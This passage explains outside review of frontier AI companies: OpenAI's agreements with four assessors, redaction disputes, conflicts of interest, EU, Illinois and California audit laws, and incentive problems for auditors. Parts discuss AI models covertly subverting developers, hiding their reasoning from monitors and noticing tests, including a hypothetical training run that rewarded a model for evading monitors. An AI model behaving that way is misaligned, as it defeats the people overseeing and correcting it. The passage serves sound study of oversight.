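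More money would not quickly solve the staffing problem. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November and presented them as the first phase of a longer programme. The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). OpenAI said the assessments would complement its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each organisation's separate task.

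Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and will see some of the safety case documentation. Mowshowitz notes that Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

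METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It will be able to sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from this run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but have not settled its scope.

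In October, METR had proposed a much larger investigation. It wanted to survey misalignment broadly, to show the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's agents, and to analyse incidents inside the company. Investigators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The Decoder reported in July that METR had already asked, after the Hugging Face attack, for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

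OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The largest run is a sensible place to start because new abilities and new kinds of misbehaviour may well appear there first, and METR can set its own priorities within it. But even excellent work on this run could miss a problem that arises in another run or only when staff use the finished model. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the collaboration "extremely narrow", although he thought the four agreements were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step.

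### What Apollo agreed to

Apollo's agreement is the best example of how embedded assessment works at OpenAI, because its terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside the company for four months. That is roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. The team will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
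2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, not having noticed an attempt is weak evidence that there hasn't been one. Evaluation awareness could undermine the second claim, as with DeepMind's tests. The first is easier to check against records, because OpenAI knows what it rewarded the model for.

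Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, for particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, would create a security risk if shared, or needs protection as intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can meet, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

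The table compares these terms with those METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about subversion |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything infeasible to provide, risky for security or protected as intellectual property |
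| Publication | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential information, whose effect Apollo can explain |

### How an unfavourable finding would reach the public

Suppose an engineer tells someone from Apollo that a training run went wrong in the spring and, for two weeks, gave the model a higher reward whenever a monitor failed to flag its work. If this is true, OpenAI trained the model to avoid detection, and the first of the four claims is false.

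If the engineer is not on OpenAI's list of approved staff and approaches Apollo himself, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with him, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would then know who wanted to talk. It might well approve the conversation, but the engineer can't be sure of that when he decides whether to contact Apollo.

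If he is on the list, Apollo checks that the run falls within the agreed models and dates, and asks for the reward settings and training logs. If it gets them, it can confirm the story without relying on him. If OpenAI withholds the logs as intellectual property, Apollo can try to compare checkpoints from before and after the two weeks. It might find that the later one evades monitors more often, but it would have trouble showing that the reward caused this.

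If Apollo can't confirm the information, it needs an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that the information is correct. The public could get any of four results.

| What Apollo has | What OpenAI does | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that confirm the story | Leaves the evidence in | The finding and the evidence for it |
| Logs that confirm the story | Redacts the evidence | The finding, with an explanation of how the redactions affect it |
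| Only the engineer's word | Attests that it is true | The finding, on OpenAI's authority |
| Only the engineer's word | Declines to attest | That OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |

The attestation rule is reasonable because the engineer might have misunderstood what he saw or be repeating a rumour, and Apollo should not publish an accusation like this on one person's word. An attestation also puts the company's statement on record, as METR's assurance checklist does.

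But if Apollo can't confirm a true account, the rule lets OpenAI keep it out of the report by declining to attest to it, without redacting anything. Apollo's right to reveal that OpenAI declined helps, because readers would at least know that something was missing. In METR's joint assessment, a company could withdraw without anyone outside learning of it. Still, Apollo's readers might not know whether the omission concerned a trivial detail or a model trained to hide from its monitors.

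Some findings will also be harder to establish than this one. A reward setting leaves a record, but if a manager tells people in a meeting to skip a test because the launch is near, the only evidence may be what they remember. Assessors can learn a lot from such accounts about how a company treats safety, and under these terms they are the findings most likely to need an attestation.

### The dispute over editorial control

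These terms came out of a dispute about who would control the assessors' reports. Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, less than a month after their pledges. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, one of whom said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

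Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators who had worked with the company before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But METR and Redwood had not been able to disclose this independently after their pilot that summer.

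The companies feared that assessors would publish trade secrets or take them to a competitor. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the assessors as they worked. Another was to ban assessors from being embedded at two companies at once. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would be harder for anyone to compare the two. If it applied only to individuals, METR could use separate teams, but it is already short of people.

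An assessor can also soften a report without a company's veto. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

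### When the conclusion survives and the evidence doesn't

On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data and staff interviews. The project began before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic treats it as separate from the work of its embedded evaluators.

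METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In its report (republished in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), METR said it had been free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

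Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have revealed commercially sensitive information and shown other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

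This is a serious argument, particularly for research methods that a competitor could copy. But readers also lost evidence about whether the acceleration would continue. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own team disagreed about the overall picture. That ambiguity made it harder for readers to take METR's word, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. A second team with the same access could check that judgement without publishing any secrets.

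The findings could also affect Anthropic's obligations. Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic agrees, the policy will require an external review of any heavily redacted risk report on a model that has crossed the threshold. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands under the policy.

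### Who pays the assessors, and what else they sell

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

A consulting firm's other business with an AI company may be a bigger problem than the assessment fee. Suppose, with invented figures, that the firm earns $10 million a year from assessing the company and $500 million from selling services with it. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the joint business by 2 percentage points, the expected loss would be $10 million, as much as the assessment fee. The firm's managers could realise this without any threat from the AI company.

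Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September setting minimum conditions for this work, such as independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, agreed that independence and transparency were critical, because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

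Anthropic says funding standards are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. If Anthropic ever wanted Faculty to formally review a risk report, Accenture's joint business would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own ban on financial interests. However, a large consulting firm may be able to supply more people than a non-profit that can't fill its vacancies.

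Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz took the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, but thought its assignment looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. A team that helps debug a training run can make the model safer, but if it also assesses that model, it is partly assessing its own work.

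Even METR, which takes no money from AI companies, needs their permission to work inside them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know it "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so. METR's president, Chris Painter, says the organisation is accountable to the public. It may take this duty seriously, but the public did not choose METR and can't replace it if they think it has been too lenient.

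### What staff can say

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October bears directly on whether its staff will talk to embedded assessors. OpenAI and the researchers have given very different accounts of the dismissal.

In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Tomek Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. In KJZZ's report, Mikita Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher fired, warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

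OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that their safety concerns had played no part in the firings. It added that its work requires a high degree of trust, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not explain how.

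Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong may well say less to assessors, even if OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing the three. The researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a research leader at OpenAI told staff the company "strongly agreed" with the researchers' recommendations.

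The list of approved staff partly meets this request, since the people on it know they have permission to talk. It helps other employees less, including those with a concern OpenAI did not anticipate when it drew up the list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on it.

None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. Access would be useful because an assessor in November could see, for example, that engineers had been worried about a test in April, without any of them having to come forward. But Slack also contains trade secrets and private remarks, and employees who knew outsiders were reading it might move their frank conversations elsewhere.

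### OpenAI's access and Altman's pledge

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Von Arx thinks the agreements fall well short of this, because the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk meaningfully to employees. Balesni later wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, added that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

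OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. In its announcement, OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord, but according to Mowshowitz it did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which sets no standard for access.

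OpenAI has come closest to meeting the pledge on technical records. An outsider who can examine source code, training data and unreleased checkpoints has far more to work with than the reviewers of DeepMind's published case did. The agreements fall much further short of employee access in letting outsiders talk to staff. An ordinary employee can question colleagues without the company's approval for each one, and can follow a problem from one team to another.

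None of the four assessments directly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. As of late November, there was no sign that any of the four organisations had published a report under the new agreements or that the terms had changed. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would give Transluce information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

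## Reviews and audits required by law

In every review so far, outsiders depended on what the developer agreed to show them or chose to publish. A law can require a company to accept a reviewer. The European Union, Illinois and California have passed laws on the outside review of AI, but none makes a reviewer's approval a condition of release.

Most AI safety laws require only that developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, largely in documents they write themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) puts California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act in this group. Illinois also requires the largest developers to hire an auditor.

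### The EU: a safety case for the regulator

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations to have. Developers must test these models and reduce the risks, but the Act lets them do the testing themselves. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires them to bring in outsiders, but signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way.

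A company that signs must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had also asked for a statement of what would invalidate it.

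The company must also have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model. They need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. The code exempts a model that is at least as safe as an existing reference model, in the company's own judgement. It also exempts a company that looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. METR is struggling to hire, so a company might have a real need for the second exemption, but it could also qualify by setting its requirements so high that nobody meets them.

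After release, the company must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This is better technical access than most outside researchers get. But these evaluators test the model rather than review the company's safety argument, and the code does not require anyone outside the company to review that argument before release. The AI Office receives the argument and can challenge it, but the company doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

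Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to source code. It can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also selects a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model but has no power to act on the alert.

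The public gets much less information, because companies that signed the code publish summaries of their reports only when, and to the extent, needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries.

### Illinois: an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an annual independent audit. Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

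The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count.

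The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions slow the auditor down, but the developer can't withhold a necessary document just because it is a trade secret, whereas Apollo has no right to see such documents at OpenAI.

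Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, such as its danger thresholds, its response to incidents and the risks of using its models internally. An auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these and related duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions and a summary, within 30 days of receiving it.

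If the attorney general or the emergency management agency asks for access to the auditor's report, the Act again lets the developer redact it. The Act also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected that they might obtain one another way.

A bad audit does not stop a model's release. The attorney general can sue over the underlying breach, such as failing to follow the framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its maximum fine in the EU would be $600 million.

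### What a compliance audit would find

Suppose Larch is large enough for the Illinois Act to apply, and it promises in its framework to test Fern by comparing 20 volunteers using the model with 20 people using a search engine. The auditor confirms that Larch did this and followed its own rules for interpreting the result, so Larch has complied. The auditor does not have to point out that a trial this small can't establish that Fern is within the limit.

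If Larch had promised 400 volunteers and used only 40, the auditor would report a deviation and Larch might have to pay a penalty. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less. The Act limits this a little by requiring developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks. But a developer that wrote a vague framework from the start doesn't have to change it.

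The Act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the audit covers this rule, an auditor might be able to examine the safety argument more directly. An auditor would have to ask, for example, whether Anthropic's miscounted staff survey was materially misleading. But the rule exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer can probably make a weak argument without breaking the rule.

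Compliance audits are better than reviews of the safety argument at finding safeguards that a company describes but doesn't run. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic's bioweapon filters ran on every account might have noticed that they were off for contractors. A company needs both kinds of review, because a safeguard can run as described even when the argument for it is bad.

The Act also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Illinois's elected representatives chose them, so the public had at least an indirect say. But the legislature did not set an acceptable probability of such an incident, and each developer still chooses the thresholds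 at which it considers a model dangerous.

### California: rules for auditors and no duty to hire one

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI reviewers. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to undergo a review. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill's framework voluntary.

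A state agency must publish criteria for the designation by January 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an organisation can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise and is free from the assessed company's control. The company can pay for the assessment at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance because of a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

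SB 813 puts more emphasis on assessing risk than the Illinois law does, so a designated organisation might be well placed to judge a safety case. But the organisation has no right to see anything the company doesn't agree to show it. It must report to the state each year on its methods, governance and funding, but doesn't have to include its findings about any company. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, an earlier version would have created one standard for legal compliance and another for safety well beyond the legal minimum. The final law doesn't include the second standard.

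AB 1405 is stricter about who can sell an audit. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 auditors must register with the state before auditing the controls an AI company needs to comply with California law. They must describe their services and methods to register, but the state does not test their competence. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or have a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A team that had helped debug a company's training runs, as Goodfire will at OpenAI, could not then audit those runs for compliance.

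The legislature weakened one of these rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company after the audit still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the independence rules.

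The audit report goes to the company and must list its limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. This list would be useful to outsiders, but the company does not have to publish the report.

| | EU Act and code | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must accept a reviewer | Companies that signed the code, for models with systemic risk, with two exceptions | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Nobody |
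| Who reviews | Evaluators the company appoints, and the AI Office | An auditor the company hires | An auditor the company hires |
| What they can see | Evaluators: the model. Commission: documents and source code on request | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| What they judge | Evaluators: the model. AI Office: also the safety argument | Compliance with the Act and with the company's own framework | Risk, or compliance with state law |
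| What the public can read | A summary, where necessary | A redacted report and a summary | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| What a bad result can lead to | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Use as evidence in a lawsuit |

### What affected people can do

None of these laws gives the affected public, such as the commuters who would breathe Larch's poison gas, a right to see a full safety case, to be heard before a release or to get an answer to an objection.

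In the EU, anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, but the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Companies that build products on these models can complain directly to the Commission's AI Office. Members of the public and civil society groups have no equivalent right, although they can still write to the office.

In Illinois, members of the public can report a serious incident to the state. Officials must review incident reports from developers, but can choose whether to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the state will publish only combined, anonymous information about them, starting in 2029. Private citizens can't sue over a breach of the Act, although they keep any rights they have under other laws. Lawmakers added the bar on private lawsuits in an amendment, according to Rewind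 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

California lets anyone report misconduct by a registered auditor, but a member of the public who has never seen the audit is unlikely to know of any. Under SB 813, the state consults consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate", while its working groups on standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers will know a lot about what is practical, but their employers will pay for audits under the resulting standards.

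Whistleblowers have more protection. The EU's general whistleblower rules cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. In Illinois, developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a substantial danger or a breach of the state's own Act to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

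The Illinois General Assembly left the auditor off the list of people staff can safely speak to. This part of the Act would therefore not clearly protect someone fired over contacts with outside safety groups, as two former OpenAI researchers say they were. An employee who knows that the auditor has received incomplete records would be safer telling the attorney general, who may not be in touch with the auditor. Adding auditors to the list would fix this.

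### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a far more ambitious audit than any of these laws requires. The auditor would use private information to check a developer's safety claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would also choose their own tests and criteria, whereas an auditor under the Illinois law can mostly accept the company's.

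The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because audits described as independent can deserve very different amounts of trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | Conclusions mainly about one system | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
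| AAL-2 | More private information and less of the company's word | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and evidence from the full range of relevant systems and processes | Greater confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a dishonest company | Ruling out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

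Anthropic's corrected answer to METR about training pressure shows how these levels might differ in practice. An auditor at the lowest level has to trust the company to find and admit such a mistake. An auditor with more access could check the training records for that pressure. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to know that the records were complete, which is much harder.

Auditors could check for undisclosed training runs by tracking how a company used its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues include among the things auditors may need to see. Suppose a company's machines could have done 100 units of work last year and its records account for 90. The missing 10 may be idle time or an undisclosed training run. The auditor would need reliable measurements from the machines themselves to tell the difference, and a dishonest company could interfere with those too.

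The proposal also accounts better than Illinois does for how quickly audits go out of date. An annual audit could be based on a model that the company replaced months ago. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when one of them fails. They would combine periodic deep audits with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly.

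Their 28 listed affiliations include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could gain work if audits became standard. Some of the people best placed to design an audit system therefore have an interest in creating one, much as AI companies have an interest in keeping it light. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, and not every author endorses all of it.

People affected by AI would get clearer reports under this proposal but little direct influence. Companies and auditors could publish redacted or summarised findings, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would see the full versions. Brundage and colleagues point out that the outsiders most affected by AI have little ability to examine or contest it, but none of their eight design principles gives those people a right to contest an audit.

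### The case for licensed auditors, and the rating agencies

Supporters of private auditors usually argue that governments lack the staff and speed to check frontier AI themselves. Under a plan from the non-profit Fathom, the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to verify that companies meet them. An organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. Participation would be voluntary for companies, and those that took part would get some protection from lawsuits. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill that became California's law.

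In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl objects that this is how credit rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate how safe the bundle was. If an agency's analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. An agency that insisted on honest ratings would have lost business at once, while any penalty for bad ratings was about a decade away and too small to threaten its survival. The government also certified these agencies.

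Scholl expects AI auditors to behave in the same way, doing the least the government allows as quickly and cheaply as they can. He notes that accountants for the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen did lose its customers after the Enron scandal, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

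Poor AI audits would be harder to detect than poor credit ratings. When enough borrowers defaulted, everyone could see that the ratings had been wrong, but AI catastrophes should be rare even if audits are poor. Suppose that ten models approved by a lax auditor are in use at any time, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that a strict audit would have prevented. The chance of ten years without such a disaster is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A regulator that revokes licences only after a disaster would probably not revoke this auditor's licence in those ten years.

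A non-profit auditor like METR has less reason to compete by being lenient than a business that needs clients. But a company that chooses its own auditor may just choose someone else if METR is strict.

Scholl's objection also applies to Illinois, where the developer chooses its auditor every year. Developers there may have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, since a favourable audit doesn't earn them a certificate or legal protection, and an unfavourable one does them little harm. If the state raised the penalties to make companies take audits seriously, that incentive would grow.

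### Would public payment, assignment or liability help?

Governments could pay the auditors. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, and it could collect money for audits in the same way. The auditor would then no longer depend on the company for its fee. But a company could avoid strict auditors if it still chose its own, and an auditor might be lenient with a company that buys its other services.

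Audits also use a lot of computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator McNerney's office. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A public budget could pay for the credits, but the auditor might still need the company's own model.

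Assigning auditors deals with auditor shopping more directly. Suppose three honest auditors would each catch a serious flaw in Fern 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the state picks one of them at random, Fern passes with the flaw 30% of the time. If Larch can try all three privately and publish whichever result it likes, Fern fails only when all three catch the flaw, which happens about 34% of the time (0.7³), and passes the other 66%.

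Licensed auditors are supposed to compete by finding better ways to measure safety, but Scholl points out that they have no reason to improve if random assignment gives them the same work regardless of how well they do it. A regulator could restore competition without rewarding auditors for pleasing clients by planting known flaws in test cases and assigning more work to the auditors who find the most. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the US, which might be able to run such tests. The greater difficulty for now is that there are so few auditors. Choosing at random among three or four organisations, some without expertise in the relevant risk, may produce worse audits than letting a company choose a good one.

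Liability is the weakest of the three remedies on its own, at least for auditors. The lax auditor in the earlier example has about a 10% chance of facing a disaster within ten years. If the firm is worth $50 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is about $5 million, even if the disaster would cost $10 billion. An extra $1 million a year from being lenient would more than cover that loss over the ten years. A law could require auditors to carry insurance for the full $10 billion. Since the yearly chance of a disaster is about 1%, a fair premium would be around $100 million a year. An insurer that might owe $10 billion would have a strong reason to check the auditor's work, but it might refuse to offer the policy.

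Developers can also have more reason to shop for a lenient auditor if an audit protects them from liability. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the first AI version of the bill would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Both versions would have made a certificate that was easy to get very valuable. In the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This removes most of the reward that worried Scholl, and also much of a company's reason to volunteer for an audit.

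Having the government assign auditors and pay them with public money would therefore answer more of Scholl's objection than any single remedy. It would still depend on a government that wants strict audits. Scholl doubts that technical facts can be kept apart from politics, and points out that vaccines became a political issue despite evidence that they are safe. A government that assigns and pays auditors can also underfund them or appoint friendly ones. A required reviewer can fail for more ordinary reasons too, as the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft did.

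### The industry's position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, holds that outside assessments supplement a company's internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that assessors can confirm a company's results, test a model with different methods or supply expertise the company lacks. The report does not cover auditing or legal compliance.

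The forum does recommend a review of the safety argument, which it calls a holistic review. Outsiders trace the reasoning from the evidence to the safety claim and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The forum advises giving them enough time and letting them discuss problems with the developer over several rounds. This is closer to what a safety case needs than the Illinois audit is, and a reviewer working this way would probably notice that Larch's trial was too small.

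It also raises practical objections that any law must address. Few organisations can do this work securely and well. There are no technical standards for testing dangerous abilities, so assessors use different methods and their results are hard to compare. Repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible if the company can't safely share its tools. Illinois legislators were less worried about the shortage of assessors. Rewind 93.5 reported that Daniel Didech, who defended keeping the audit in the bill, said small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the job. Large accounting firms have many people who can check whether a company followed a procedure, but fewer who could tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

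The forum wants developers to bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It suggests that a narrow check may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, and that more thorough testing could help as a model gets close. This would be a sensible way to use scarce assessors if someone other than the developer decided how close the model was. But the forum leaves that decision to the developer, so a company that underestimates how close its model is will also commission too little review to discover the mistake.

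## The Nimrod aircraft: an independent review that missed a fatal fault

A reviewer who has access to a safety case through a law or a contract may still not read it. This is what went wrong with the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) completed and accepted it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. On 2 September 2006, the year after they finished, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

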